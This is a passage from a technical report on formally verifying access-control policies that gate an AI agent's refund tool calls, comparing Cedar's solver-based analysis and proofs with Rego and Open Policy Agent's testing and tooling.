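The formula is unsatisfiable, as it should be, and the solver didn't have to consider any other team. A solution could still contain a cycle between teams C and D, but the expression can't access what is above C or D, so the cycle can't affect its value.

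For the retailer's three refund policies, the footprint contains the principal, the action, the order, its buyer and the supervisors' team. Only three constraints matter. The first is that the supervisors' team isn't above itself. The second is that if the supervisors' team is above the principal, every team above it is also above the principal. The third is the same rule for the buyer.

### Soundness and completeness

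An analysis is sound if everything it reports as proved holds for all inputs, and complete if every violation it reports can happen. An unsound analysis may miss a flaw in the policies, while an incomplete one wastes people's time with false alarms, and they may stop reading its reports.

Cutler and colleagues state their theorem for equivalence, which means that two expressions always match the same requests. The solver's formula combines the footprint constraints with the claim that exactly one expression is true. The theorem is that this formula is unsatisfiable if and only if, for every well-formed input that fits the schema, both expressions are true or neither is. An expression that isn't true may be false or produce an error.

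By 2024, Cutler and colleagues had proved this on paper, and proofs in Lean were under way. Torlak points out that the paper proof covered only part of the language and gave no method for turning a solver's solution into a valid Cedar request and entity store. AWS released the compiler with Lean proofs as open source in June 2025, and Cedar (2025) released a Rust version that November. Torlak's SymCert framework, presented in 2026, proves the whole process correct, from policies to counterexamples.

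Completeness is unusual among such tools. AWS has long used an analyzer called Zelkova to check its cloud's access rules, about a billion times a day. Torlak describes Zelkova's encoding as sound but not complete, even though the language it analyzes is much simpler than Cedar, with no nested expressions or hierarchies.

The first attempt at a machine-checked proof of the translation, in Dafny, took roughly 8,000 lines for part of the language and was hard to maintain. Torlak replaced it with two simpler properties. The first, reducibility, applies when every fact is known. The compiler then has nothing to leave open, so its output must be a plain answer, and that answer must match the engine's. The second, interpretability, is that it makes no difference whether one fills in the unknowns before or after translation. For a $450 refund, one can put 450 into the request and compile the policy,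 or compile the policy with an unknown amount and put 450 into the formula. Together they give the result:

```
the engine's answer on known facts
  = compile the policy with the facts filled in     (reducibility)
  = compile it with unknowns, then fill in the facts (interpretability)
```

Given these two properties, the proof that the compiler is correct takes four lines of Lean. The hard part is proving the properties, operator by operator, but developers can reuse those results for the other components.

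### Which inputs the theorem covers

The theorem covers only well-formed inputs, so the AWS Open Source Blog's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* slightly overstates the guarantee when it promises results that "exactly match how your policies will behave in production". According to Cedar's documentation of the theorems, the entity hierarchy must be valid, and the store must contain every entity that the policies, the request or the store itself refers to. Torlak defends the second condition by arguing that almost every interesting property fails if entities can be missing from the store.

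The condition excludes a failure that matters to the retailer. When an order's record is missing, the original final-sale rule fails with an error, but the rewritten one still blocks the refund. The two rules differ only in that case, so the analysis would report them as equivalent. A developer who trusted that report might replace the safe, rewritten rule with the shorter original.

The theorem is also broader than the retailer's data in some ways, because the solver considers every entity store that fits the schema, and a schema can't declare that `refunded` is never negative. The safer form of the repeat-refund rule computes `5000 - resource.refunded`, which overflows if `refunded` is near the lowest value of a Long. A check for possible errors would therefore report an order with an earlier refund of about minus nine quintillion dollars. This counterexample is valid in Cedar, but the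 retailer may know that its database can't contain such an order.

### From an infinite solution to a finite counterexample

SymCert has four components, all written in Lean:

- The symbolic compiler translates each policy into a formula.
- The symbolic authorizer combines the formulas, requiring at least one `permit` and no `forbid` to be `some true`. It is 16 lines long.
- The hierarchy enforcer adds the constraints on the footprint.
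- The counterexample extractor turns the solver's solution into a Cedar request and entity store.

The earlier work mainly lacked an extractor. A Cedar entity store is a finite list of records, but the function `teamTeams` has to return a value for every possible team, and there are infinitely many. The solver's solution may also break hierarchy rules outside the footprint.

Suppose that in the solver's answer to the query about refunds of $500 or more, `userTeams` returns `supervisors` and `staff` for every user, and `teamTeams` returns `staff` for every team. This satisfies all the footprint constraints, but it makes `staff` its own ancestor. Torlak shows the same problem with categories of courses on a learning site.

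The extractor first repairs the hierarchy. It keeps the solver's answer for the entities in the footprint, so the principal is still in both teams and `staff` is still above `supervisors`. It empties the set of teams above every other entity, including `staff`. This removes the cycle without changing the policies' results, because evaluating them never uses the teams above `staff`.

Next, the extractor has to choose which entities to put in the store. A solver returns each function as a finite table with a default value for all other inputs, so a solution contains only finitely many entities. The extractor collects the entities that appear in the policies, the request and the tables, and writes a record for each. Every entity referred to then has a record, and the result is a valid input that the retailer can run.

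This argument works only if the property depends only on the meaning of the policies. Under a corresponding rule in Cedar's documentation, developers who write their own checks must make each condition depend only on expressions that occur in the policies. A condition about a team that no policy mentions would fall outside the footprint, so false alarms could return.

### What the proofs still trust

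SymCert has 2,239 lines of code and 21,747 lines of proofs. About a quarter of the code, 566 lines, has no proof. This part connects Lean to the solver. Cedar's documentation labels the step that writes formulas out as SMT-LIB text as trusted, and its guarantee for the step that reads solutions back assumes that cvc5 is sound.

The solver, cvc5, is a large separate program, and a security team has to trust it more when it answers "unsatisfiable", the answer the team most wants, than when it returns a solution. If a solution is wrong, the team can catch the mistake by running the counterexample through the ordinary Cedar engine, as the example code for the Cedar Rust library does. If cvc5 wrongly answers "unsatisfiable", the analysis reports a proof of something false, and the team has no counterexample to run.

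The proofs also don't cover the Rust port of SymCert that AWS runs in production. The developers test the port against the Lean version every day with random inputs, as they do with Cedar's engine.

### How long the checks take

Decidability guarantees that a correct procedure will finish, but the procedure might take far too long. Even formulas with only true-or-false variables can be slow to solve in bad cases, and strings and bit vectors add to the solver's work. The translation can also be slow. According to Cedar's documentation, the time needed to compute footprints in the straightforward way grows at least as fast as the square of the policy's size for some policies, and the developers have written an optimized compiler to avoid this. Measured times are a better guide to speed in practice than theory.

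Cutler and colleagues timed a check that a developer might run after refactoring policies, to see whether the new version is equivalent to the old one. In three applications, they replaced each policy that listed several actions with separate policies for the individual actions. The two versions are equivalent unless the schema places further actions under the listed ones, because a list also covers those actions and a test for one exact action doesn't. For each application, they timed both an equivalent and a non-equivalent case, with 50 runs of each. The median time for translating and solving ranged from 45 to 134 milliseconds.

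Torlak measured more applications, using a demonstration tool to run 1,527 queries on eight examples that Cedar's developers had published. In every application, the median query took under 20 milliseconds to generate and under 40 to solve. All the queries together took about 23 seconds on a computer with a quad-core Intel i5 processor. For four of the applications, the median solving time rounded to zero, probably because the compiler had already simplified most formulas to true or false. These results are encouraging for a retailer that wants to check every policy change. But the largest application had only 15 policies, and the median shows little about the slowest query, so a company with thousands of policies should measure its own query times.

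New checks are also quick to build once the framework exists. Torlak modelled five analyses from an AWS service in under an hour, using 39 lines of code, and proved them sound and complete in another seven hours. Extending SymCert to Cedar's date and time type took eight days, though the developer was new to Lean.

The demonstration tool reported likely mistakes in three of the eight applications, two in each. They were policies that another policy shadowed or made redundant. A redundant `permit` grants no extra access, but an administrator who deletes it to revoke access will not succeed, because another policy still grants that access.

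## Which properties of a policy set can be proved

Cedar's solver can check many statements about the retailer's policies, so the team has to decide which ones are worth checking. Most of the useful ones compare sets of requests.

The definitions here apply to one combination of principal type, action and resource type, such as a signed-in user calling ProcessRefund through AWS's gateway. An input is a request of that combination together with an entity store. Let U be the set of all well-formed inputs that fit the schema, and let A(P) be the set of inputs that a policy set P allows. A policy p matches an input if p evaluates to true on it, and M(p) is the set of inputs that p matches.

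### The standard checks

| Property | Statement | Example for the retailer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| p never errors | p is true or false on every input in U | `refundAmount < 500` can't fail, but a rule that adds two amounts can overflow |
| P always allows | A(P) = U | A discount for orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 |
| P always denies | A(P) is empty | Refunds only for customers whose tier is both Gold and Platinum |
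| P and Q are equivalent | A(P) = A(Q) | The team rewrites `refundAmount < 500` as `refundAmount <= 499` |
| Q is more permissive than P | A(Q) contains all of A(P) and more | The team raises the cap from $500 to $600 |
| Q is less permissive than P | A(P) contains all of A(Q) and more | The team adds a rule against refunding final sales |
| P and Q are incomparable | Each allows something the other denies | "Under $500 for anyone" becomes "under $1,000 for Platinum customers only" |
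| P and Q are disjoint | A(P) and A(Q) have no input in common | One agent's policies cover refunds under $500, and another's cover larger ones |
| Permit q shadows permit p | M(q) contains M(p) | Platinum customers may have refunds under $300, but everyone may have refunds under $500 |
| Forbid f cancels permit p | M(f) contains M(p) | One rule permits Gold refunds under $100, and another forbids Gold refunds under $500 |

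The team can build every row of this table from the eleven checks in version 4.11.1 of Cedar's command-line tool. The developers have proved all eleven sound and complete. The tool checks one combination of types at a time and prints a counterexample when a property fails.

It also ignores policy templates, which are policies with blanks that a service fills in for particular users or resources. Its analysis commands have no option for the separate file that lists how the service filled in the blanks. A retailer that grants refund rights through templates could therefore see "VERIFIED" for a property that those grants break.

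AWS gives an example of a rule that can never apply. Writing `tier` for the customer's tier tag, its condition is:

```
tier == "Gold" && tier == "Platinum"
```

A tag has only one value, so no customer satisfies this. The author meant `||`. Here the mistake is safe, since customers with a valid claim will soon complain. In another of AWS's examples the mistake gives access away:

```
orderQuantity >= 100 || orderQuantity < 100 || tier == "Platinum"
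```

Every whole number satisfies one of the first two conditions, so the rule grants a bulk discount on an order for a single item. A test with a Platinum customer and a large order would pass, and only a test that expects a denial would reveal the problem.

In AWS's example of a cancelled permit, one rule permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers and another forbids refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. Any amount under $100 is also under $500, and `forbid` overrides `permit`, so the first rule never allows a refund. Each rule looks reasonable alone, and the conflict appears only when someone compares them.

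AWS's gateway runs such checks on the whole policy set when an operator attaches policies. If the analysis detects an error, the operation fails and returns a description of the problem. AWS's *class PolicyValidationMode* includes a strict setting called FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS. But operators sometimes intend the behavior that the analysis flags. A retailer that wants to freeze all refunds during an attack would write a `forbid` that cancels every refund permit, which is a pattern the analysis looks for. Operators presumably need a way to bypass the check in an emergency.

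The check for shadowed permits compares policies in pairs, so it can miss a policy that is redundant only because of several others combined. Suppose one policy permits refunds under $300, another permits refunds from $200 to $499, and a third permits refunds from $100 to $400. The first two together cover everything the third permits, though neither does alone. The team can catch this by deleting the third policy and checking whether the smaller policy set is equivalent to the original.

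Like the rest of the analysis, the error check assumes that no entity is missing from the store, so it reports that the retailer's original final-sale rule never produces an error.

### Comparing an old version with a new one

Policies change often, and a team usually wants to know what a change does before it takes effect. Two subset checks can classify any change. The first tests whether the new version allows every request the old one allows, and the second tests whether the old version allows every request the new one allows. If both hold, the versions are equivalent, and if neither holds, they are incomparable.

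AWS illustrates this with an edit to a bulk discount rule for orders of at least 50 items. The old rule made an exception for orders that included limited-edition products. The new one adds a condition to the exception:

```
before:  unless { the order includes limited_edition }
after:   unless { the order includes limited_edition &&
                  orderQuantity > 200 }
```

The edit makes the discount policy more permissive even though it adds a condition, because the condition is in the `unless` clause and so fewer orders fall under the exception. The new version allows every limited-edition order from 50 to 200 items that the old one denied, such as an order for 73 items. The analysis reports "More permissive" for discounts and "Equivalent" for refunds, which the edit didn't touch.

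The AWS Open Source Blog gives an example of the opposite surprise, in which a rewritten policy allows less than the original. A photo-sharing service lets people view their own photos and other people's public image files. A developer splits this single rule into a permit for owners, a permit for image files, and a `forbid` for private photos. The comparison returns "Less permissive", because the `forbid` overrides both permits and so stops owners from viewing their own private photos. The developer then moves the privacy test into an `unless` clause on the second permit, which restricts only that permit, and the comparison returns "Equivalent".

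A developer who edits a `forbid` must compare complete policy sets, because a set that contains only `forbid` rules denies everything. Any two such sets are therefore equivalent, whatever their conditions. If the developer puts the old and new versions of the final-sale rule in separate files and compares the files as policy sets, the result will be "equivalent" even if the new version blocks nothing. Cedar's documentation makes this point and describes separate checks that compare which inputs two policies match.

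### Proving the retailer's own rule

The standard checks don't cover requirements specific to one company. Suppose the finance team wants proof that the policies never allow a refund above $500. The team can write a second policy set, B, that allows everything the requirement allows. The gateway never enforces B, which is used only for comparison with the original policies.

```
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
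when { context.input.refundAmount <= 500 };

permit (principal, action, resource)
unless { action == AgentCore::Action::"ProcessRefund" };
```

B is designed to deny only refunds above $500. It lets anyone refund any order up to that amount, and its second rule permits every other action because the requirement concerns only refunds. If A(P) is a subset of A(B), the requirement holds. Cedar's tool calls this check `implies`, and the solver looks for an input that P allows and B denies. Any such input is a refund above $500, which violates the requirement.

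Now suppose that the policies in force, P, are the retailer's original four-line rule, which permits refunds under $500, and a newer rule for Platinum customers. Call the first one the standard rule. The Platinum rule is:

```
permit (principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
        action == AgentCore::Action::"ProcessRefund",
        resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"retail-gateway")
when { principal.hasTag("customer_tier") &&
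       principal.getTag("customer_tier") == "Platinum" };
```

Write `a` for the refund amount and `platinum` for the condition of the Platinum rule. For a refund through this gateway, the query is:

```
P allows:   a < 500 or platinum
B allows:   a <= 500
query:      (a < 500 or platinum) and not (a <= 500)
```

The last part forces `a` to be at least 501. That makes `a < 500` false, so the solver has to make `platinum` true, and nothing prevents it. The solver might return this counterexample:

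```
principal:  a user whose customer_tier tag is "Platinum"
action:     ProcessRefund
resource:   the gateway "retail-gateway"
context:    { "input": { "orderId": "", "refundAmount": 501 } }
```

The Platinum rule has no cap. The team adds `context.input.refundAmount <= 500` to its condition, and the query becomes:

```
(a < 500 or (platinum and a <= 500)) and not (a <= 500)
```

Both alternatives inside the first bracket now contradict the last part. The query is unsatisfiable, so the policies never allow a refund above $500.

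The repaired Platinum rule is almost pointless because it adds only refunds of exactly $500 to what the standard rule already permits. If the author had written `<`, the tool would report the rule as shadowed. A better repair might be to leave both permits alone and add a `forbid` for amounts above 500. The query is then unsatisfiable whatever the permits contain, so the cap still holds if a colleague adds another permit later. The comparison in the `forbid` involves no arithmetic, so it can't overflow and cause the engine to skip the rule.

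A bound can also set a minimum. The team could write a policy set L that permits every signed-in user to receive refunds from $1 to $50, and check that A(L) lies inside A(P). If someone later adds a `forbid` to P that is broad enough to block some of these refunds, the solver returns an example of a blocked refund.

### Earlier analyzers

*Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) traces property checks of this kind back two decades. In 2005, Fisler and colleagues presented Margrave, an early tool for analyzing policies written in XACML, an XML-based access control language. Margrave turned a policy into a decision diagram, a graph in which each path tests facts about a request and ends in a decision. Given the diagrams for two versions of a policy, it could find the requests whose outcome had changed. According to Cutler and colleagues, Margrave covered only a limited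 part of XACML.

Hughes and Bultan translated XACML policies into formulas with only true-or-false variables. They checked only cases up to a fixed size, so their analysis could miss violations in larger ones.

Backes, Bolignano and colleagues (2018) raised that objection in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, which presented Zelkova, the analyzer for AWS's cloud access rules. Zelkova's users write their requirements as bounding policies. In one example, a university wants people to read course files only from its own network. The bound permits reading the files from that network and permits every other action from anywhere, like the second rule in B. Administrators write the bound in the policy language, so they don't have to learn a separate one for requirements.

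In 2018 Zelkova could report that a policy failed a requirement but couldn't show the user a request that broke it, a feature Backes and colleagues listed as future work. Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly selected questions within 160 milliseconds. AWS's storage console used it to label each storage area public or not public, and internal auditing tools used it to scan AWS's own accounts. A threat-detection service used it to check that a new customer's policies granted at least the permissions the service needed, which is a lower limit on access rather than an upper one. Zelkova's use has since grown from at most tens of millions of calls a day to a billion, according to Torlak.

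Few customers can write a bound, however. *Access Control Verification for Everyone* describes an AWS service, IAM Access Analyzer, that instead works out properties of the existing policies. Customers then identify which of those properties they intended.

### What "every input" includes

The proof about $500 refunds covers every request and entity store in U, so it doesn't depend on the retailer's actual customers and orders. It remains valid when the retailer hires staff, takes new orders or adds a customer tier. The team must repeat the check only when the policies or the schema change.

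The same breadth produces counterexamples that can't currently occur at the company. Say the retailer has three tiers, Standard, Gold and Platinum, and a developer replaces `tier == "Gold" || tier == "Platinum"` with `tier != "Standard"`. Nothing changes for existing customers, but the schema allows a tier to be any string, so the comparison returns "More permissive" with a customer whose tier is "Bronze" or an empty string. This finding is irrelevant today, but if the retailer later adds a Bronze tier, the new condition will give Bronze customers the Gold refunds, so the developer may still prefer the original.

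A team can exclude such cases by putting its assumption into the bound, as an extra permit for every input that breaks the assumption:

```
permit (principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser, action, resource)
unless { principal.hasTag("customer_tier") &&
         ["Standard", "Gold", "Platinum"]
           .contains(principal.getTag("customer_tier")) };
```

If the bound contains no `forbid` rules, the solver can now return a signed-in customer as a counterexample only if that customer has one of the three tiers. The result then depends on the assumption, which the analysis doesn't check against the company's data. A retailer that controls its schema could instead represent tiers as an enumerated entity type, a newer Cedar feature that limits a type to a declared list of names.

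### What the checks leave open

None of these checks can establish that a rule is wise. The $500 proof would still hold if the retailer refunded $499 to anyone who asked. A person chose the $500 limit, and the solver cannot detect whether $200 would have been the right one.

A proof of an upper bound also doesn't show that the agent can still do useful work, because a policy set that denies every request satisfies every upper bound. Lower bounds help, but only for the requests that the team thought to include. To handle a complaint, an agent may have to look up the order, check the delivery and then issue the refund, and the customer doesn't get the money if any one of those permissions is missing. Each check also considers only a single request, so the team can't use these checks to limit a customer's total refunds over a month.

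The comparisons also do not measure how much access a change adds. An edit that allows one extra order and an edit that opens every order to everyone both count as "more permissive".

### Counting what a policy allows

*Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies* (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring access by counting the requests a policy allows. Its tool, Quacky, translates AWS and Microsoft Azure policies into formulas and passes them to a solver that counts solutions within a size limit instead of searching for one.

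Their main example is a mistake that AWS made in December 2021. An update to the policy for AWS's automated support systems was meant to add some permissions, but it also added GetObject, which reads the contents of stored files. A bot published the change, several people on GitHub raised concerns, and AWS removed the permission. Assuming that file names have at most 100 characters, Eiers and colleagues counted:

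| Version | Actions allowed | Requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 24 | 4.09 × 10^138 |
| With the mistake | 47 | 2.22 × 10^205 |
| After the correction | 46 | 1.78 × 10^205 |

If AWS had removed a harmless-looking action called DescribeJob instead of GetObject, the count would have stayed at 2.22 × 10^205. So the count distinguishes the dangerous addition from a minor one, which a result of "more permissive" cannot do. But Eiers and colleagues say that GetObject increased permissiveness by almost an order of magnitude, while their figures show an increase of about 25%. The intended part of the update multiplied the count by more than 10^66, so an administrator who watched only the total would probably have missed the mistake.

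These numbers are so large because the tool counts all possible names, most of which no file will ever have. In another example, a policy meant for a few users allows 8.39 × 10^10 user IDs because one entry ends in a wildcard. Without that entry, the count is two. An organization that knows its real files or users can add them as a constraint, and the tool then counts only those.

Counting can also measure how much two policies differ. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) separately counts the requests that only the first policy allows and those that only the second allows. Separate counts are most informative for incomparable policies, where each policy allows some requests that the other doesn't, because a single total could hide large changes in both directions.

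AWS uses a limited form of counting in production. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek et al., 2024) explains that Zelkova treats a policy as public if, apart from access by trusted parties, it allows requests from more than 2^24 internet addresses, or about 16.8 million. Because ordinary SMT solvers don't count solutions, Zelkova groups addresses that the policy treats alike, tests one address from each group, and adds up the sizes of the groups that pass. In one example, groups of 2^24 and 2^25 addresses pass, for a total of about 50 million, so the policy is public. The method took under three seconds for 99.999% of 700,000 policies. AWS chose the threshold after talking to customers, so it reflects a judgment about what people mean by "public".

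*Quantitative Policy Repair for Access Control on the Cloud* (Eiers, Sankaran and Bultan, 2023) presents a method that tightens a policy step by step until the number of requests the policy allows falls to a chosen limit, while keeping a given list of requests possible.

For the retailer's agent, raw counts would be a poor guide to financial risk. The standard rule, `refundAmount < 500`, allows 2^63 + 500 different amounts because a Cedar Long can be negative and the rule has no lower limit. Raising the cap to $5,000 would let the agent pay out ten times as much per refund, but would add only 4,500 amounts to more than nine quintillion. If the rule also required a positive amount, raising the cap would increase the count about tenfold, from 499 to 4,999.

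## What Rego can express and what analysis it gives up

Every proof about the retailer's policies so far has depended on restrictions on what Cedar policies can do. Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source policy engine, uses Rego, a language with far fewer restrictions. Companies mostly run OPA to check cloud configurations before they take effect, but Rego can test any structured data, including an agent's tool call.

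### The refund policy in Rego

Rego's design comes from Datalog, a database query language in which rules derive new facts from stored ones. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* explains that Rego extends Datalog to nested documents such as JSON. A rule reads the request from a document called `input` and stored facts from one called `data`. Neither document has a required structure, so a request has a principal or a resource only if the team includes one.

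The retailer's three refund policies look like this in Rego, with the matching parts of the Cedar versions as comments:

```
package refunds

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.tool == "ProcessRefund"
    permitted
    not forbidden
}

order := data.orders[input.args.orderId]

# Cedar: permit ... when { resource.buyer == principal &&
#                          context.input.refundAmount < 500 };
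permitted if {
    order.buyer == input.user
    input.args.refundAmount < 500
}

# Cedar: permit (principal in Team::"supervisors", ...);
permitted if "supervisors" in graph.reachable(data.memberOf, [input.user])

# Cedar: forbid ... when { resource.finalSale };
forbidden if order.finalSale
```

A rule holds if every line in its braces holds. If several rules share a name, only one of them has to hold. The function `graph.reachable` follows the links in the team data from Dana to `west-supervisors` and on to `supervisors`, so the supervisor rule permits her refunds.

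Cutler and colleagues point out that Rego has no built-in concept of allowing or denying. Here, `forbidden` overrides `permitted` only because the team wrote `not forbidden`, and a request that matches nothing gets `false` only because of the `default` line. If someone adds a second `allow` rule, requests that satisfy it bypass the final-sale rule. Cedar's theorems rule this out for every policy set, but a Rego team has to check its own policy whenever it changes.

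In Rego, an expression that refers to a missing field is undefined, and a rule that depends on it doesn't hold. A missing order record therefore disables the final-sale rule, as it does in Cedar. Cedar at least reports an error along with its decision, but OPA doesn't treat an undefined value as an error. The safe version of the rule is `forbidden if not order.finalSale == false`.

In return for these risks, the team gets a much larger language. A Rego policy can define its own functions, search text with regular expressions, read the clock, and query an outside service while it decides. It can also loop over a list, which makes possible a rule that Cedar can't state:

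```
forbidden if {
    total := sum([cost |
        some line in order.lines
        cost := line.price * line.quantity
    ])
    input.args.refundAmount > total
}
```

This rule adds up the lines of the order, however many there are, and forbids a refund larger than the total. It also forbids any positive refund when the record is missing, because the list is then empty and the total is zero.

### Whether software can analyze every Rego policy

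Cutler and colleagues argue that an analyzer for Rego would be difficult to build because the equivalence of Datalog programs is undecidable. The theorem they cite, published by Oded Shmueli in 1993, concerns programs with recursive rules, meaning rules that refer to themselves directly or through other rules. But according to Open Policy Agent's *rego_recursion_error*, OPA rejects recursive rules when it compiles a policy, so that every evaluation ends. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether the equivalence of Rego policies is decidable.

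Without recursion, the answer depends on what else the language contains. If the rules also lack negation and built-in functions, equivalence is decidable, because a program can expand them into a finite list of alternatives and compare those. Rego's `not` is enough to make the question undecidable again, as this policy illustrates:

```
allow if {
    is_start(input.log[0])
    is_end(input.log[count(input.log) - 1])
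    not bad_step
}

bad_step if {
    some i, state in input.log
    i > 0
    not follows(input.log[i - 1], state)
}
```

A Rego policy can check a log that supposedly records a program's run, with one memory state per entry. The policy allows the log if the first state is the program's starting state, the last is a halted state, and each state after the first follows from the one before. OPA can do this check without recursion. A log that the policy allows exists if and only if the program eventually halts. An analyzer that could tell, for every Rego policy, whether it ever allows anything could therefore tell whether any program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

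The example uses arithmetic to step through the list, but the problem remains without arithmetic. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can decide, for every formula of first-order logic, whether some finite structure makes the formula true. Non-recursive Datalog with negation can express such formulas, so his result applies to Rego. It also applies to checking whether two policies are equivalent, since a policy that never allows anything is equivalent to one that denies everything. Cutler and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds, though for a different reason.

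Built-in functions also make Rego policies harder to analyze. If an analyzer treats Rego's numbers as exact integers, analyzing a rule with multiplication can require determining whether a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, which is also undecidable in general. Cedar avoids this because its numbers have only 64 bits. When a policy calls an outside service, an analyzer can't determine the reply from the policy's text, so it has to consider every possible reply.

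Particular Rego policies may still be analyzable. Apart from `graph.reachable`, the retailer's three refund rules would translate into a solver's formulas much as the Cedar versions do. Typical policies can also be much easier to analyze than the worst case. The problem that AWS's Zelkova solves is PSPACE-complete, as Backes and colleagues note, so some policies probably take exponential time. Zelkova still produces most of its answers in a fraction of a second. *Using First-Order Logic to Reason about Policies* similarly finds that questions about permissions are hard in general but tractable under restrictions that probably hold for most real policies.

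*Formal Verification for Preventing Misconfigured Access Policies in Kubernetes Clusters* (Sissodiya, Chiquito and colleagues, 2025) seems to come closest to applying a solver to the kind of policy usually written in Rego. Kubernetes runs software across many servers, and OPA often checks changes to it. Sissodiya and colleagues model Kubernetes roles and admission rules in first-order logic and use an SMT solver to search for violations of stated requirements. In three case studies, they expose a bypass of image checks, a hidden route to administrator rights, and a breach between customers who share a cluster. But their testbed evaluates policies with AuthzForce, an XACML engine, so the work supports the general approach more than it shows that a tool can analyze existing Rego code.

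A Rego analyzer could also limit the size of its inputs, for example by checking every order with up to 20 lines. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) describes such a compromise for CEL, another expression language for policies. The tool checks nested structures only to a depth the user sets. Every violation it reports is real, but it could miss a violation that needs a deeper structure.

Anyone building such a tool for Rego would first need a formal semantics, which is a precise definition of the language. Cutler and colleagues list none for Rego in their comparison of policy languages. Without one, nobody can prove that OPA, or a separate Rust interpreter such as Regorus, returns the right answer for every policy.

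### Tests, linters and type checks

Rego users rely mainly on unit tests, which the command `opa test` runs. The keyword `with` substitutes chosen values for the input, the stored data or even a built-in function, so a test can imitate an outside service. The retailer might test its final-sale rule like this:

```
test_final_sale_denied if {
    not allow with input as {
        "tool": "ProcessRefund", "user": "dana",
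        "args": {"orderId": "A-1190", "refundAmount": 4000}
    } with data.orders as {"A-1190": {"finalSale": true}}
}
```

The test passes, but perhaps for the wrong reason. Unless the team data is also loaded, Dana doesn't count as a supervisor, so the policy would deny the refund even without the final-sale rule.

OPA can report which lines of a policy the tests executed, which reveals rules that no test reaches. But tests can execute every line and still miss errors. For example, tests with refunds of $450 and $4,000 run every line of the customer rule but miss the negative refunds it permits. *ReATest* generates tests from a graph of the paths through a Rego policy. It reports cutting the size of test suites by 35.43% on average while covering 64.57% of the graph's transitions, which would leave more than a third untested. The two percentages add up to exactly 100, so one may have been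 derived from the other by mistake.

The command `opa check` finds syntax errors, unknown names and mismatched types without running the policy. Styra's *Renovating Rego* recommends it as the first step in cleaning up old policies, with unit tests after every change. A linter called Regal, which Open Policy Agent describes as partly written in Rego itself, looks for suspicious patterns. One common mistake would matter for the retailer's discounts:

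```
no_seasonal if input.args.products[_] != "seasonal"
```

This expression holds if at least one product isn't seasonal, although it appears to require that none are, because Rego searches for any value that makes the expression true. To require that no product is seasonal, the policy needs `not "seasonal" in input.args.products`. A linter can flag the pattern, but it can't determine what the retailer meant to require.

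Rego's type checker can catch more errors if it has a JSON schema for the input. In one of Open Policy Agent's examples, a rule against software images from untrusted sources misspells `kind` as `kinds`. Without a schema, the checker misses the error, and the rule reports no violations for an input that contains two. When a schema is supplied, the checker points to the misspelled name and lists the valid ones. It ignores some schema features, including lists of allowed values, and doesn't test whether the input fits the schema. Cutler and colleagues say that nobody has proved the checker sound.

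Partial evaluation comes closest to policy analysis. The team gives OPA some of the facts, marks the rest as unknown, and gets back the remaining conditions. For the customer who bought A-1182, with only the amount unknown, the remaining condition is that the refund is below $500. This result covers every amount, but only for one customer and one order. If the team leaves everything unknown, the result is little simpler than the original policy, and OPA doesn't search for values that satisfy it.

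For *RegoMender* (2026), Zhang, Kong and colleagues collected 1,159 real defects and their fixes from public code repositories. In 196 cases, about one in six, the faulty policy passed `opa check` and failed only in `opa test`. In 698, fixing the first error exposed another kind of error. They kept a defect only if one of the two commands detected it, so the collection can't show how many mistakes get past both. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) applies similar standards to Rego generated by language models, counting a policy as correct if it compiles, satisfies Regal and passes tests of permitted and forbidden requests.

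### The speed comparison

Cutler and colleagues also compared how fast the two engines make decisions. They wrote policies in both languages for a document store, a code-hosting site and a to-do list, then generated random data and requests. Each measurement covered 200 data sets with 500 requests each, and both engines had to return the same decision for every request. Based on median times averaged over all data sizes, Cedar 3.0.1 was 60.4 times faster than Rego 0.61.0 on the document store, 80.8 times on the code-hosting site and 42.8 times on the to-do list.

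Much of the difference comes from nested groups. Cedar's entity store already lists all of an entity's ancestors, and the timings exclude preparing this data. The Rego policies instead called `graph.reachable` to find them during each decision. As the document store grew from 5 to 50 entities of each type, Rego's median time rose from 76 to 676 microseconds, while Cedar's rose from 4 to 5. Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that computing memberships in advance would help Rego a great deal, but they chose to keep that logic in the policy. Their comparison therefore shows how fast one natural way of writing these policies runs, and is less informative about how the engines would perform on the same prepared data.

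The benchmark comes from Cedar's developers and uses versions from before OPA 1.0. OPA lists automatic optimization among Rego's design principles, though Cutler and colleagues warn that small changes to a policy can affect its speed in surprising ways. The difference in speed may not matter for an agent. On the largest document store, 99% of Rego's decisions took about two milliseconds or less, and a language model usually takes far longer to produce the tool call.

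### Rego in agent products

Developers can use Rego through Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit or through the AI SDK, Vercel's library for building AI applications. The SDK has a package that queries OPA about each tool call. According to AI SDK's *Policy-Based Tool Approvals*, a policy can allow a call, deny it or hold it for a person to approve. Its decision can also depend on earlier messages and calls in the same run. Teams can first run a policy in shadow mode, which logs its decisions without enforcing them.

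The package denies a call if OPA fails with an error, but it allows a call that matches no rule, unless the team writes a default denial. An undefined value can therefore let through a call that a rule was meant to deny. Suppose a rule denies any call where `input.args.refundAmount` is above 500, and a developer renames the argument to `amount`. The rule is then undefined and never matches, so a $4,000 refund goes ahead. For tools that an agent discovers through MCP, AI SDK provides a wrapper that sends unmatched calls to a person instead.

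Overlapping rules cause a different problem, because the package must produce one decision and Rego treats two different values for it as an error. If one rule allows refunds under $500 and another requires approval for repeat refunds, a repeat refund of $450 matches both. The package then denies the call, which is safe, but nobody gets the chance to approve it.

*Rego Policy Language for OAuth 2.0 Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, would go further and have agents submit their own Rego policies. It builds on OAuth, the standard through which users let one program act on their account with another. An agent would send a policy with its request for access, stating the limits it will keep to. An authorization server would approve the policy, and the service the agent uses would then check each call against it. The draft expires on December 11, 2026 unless renewed.

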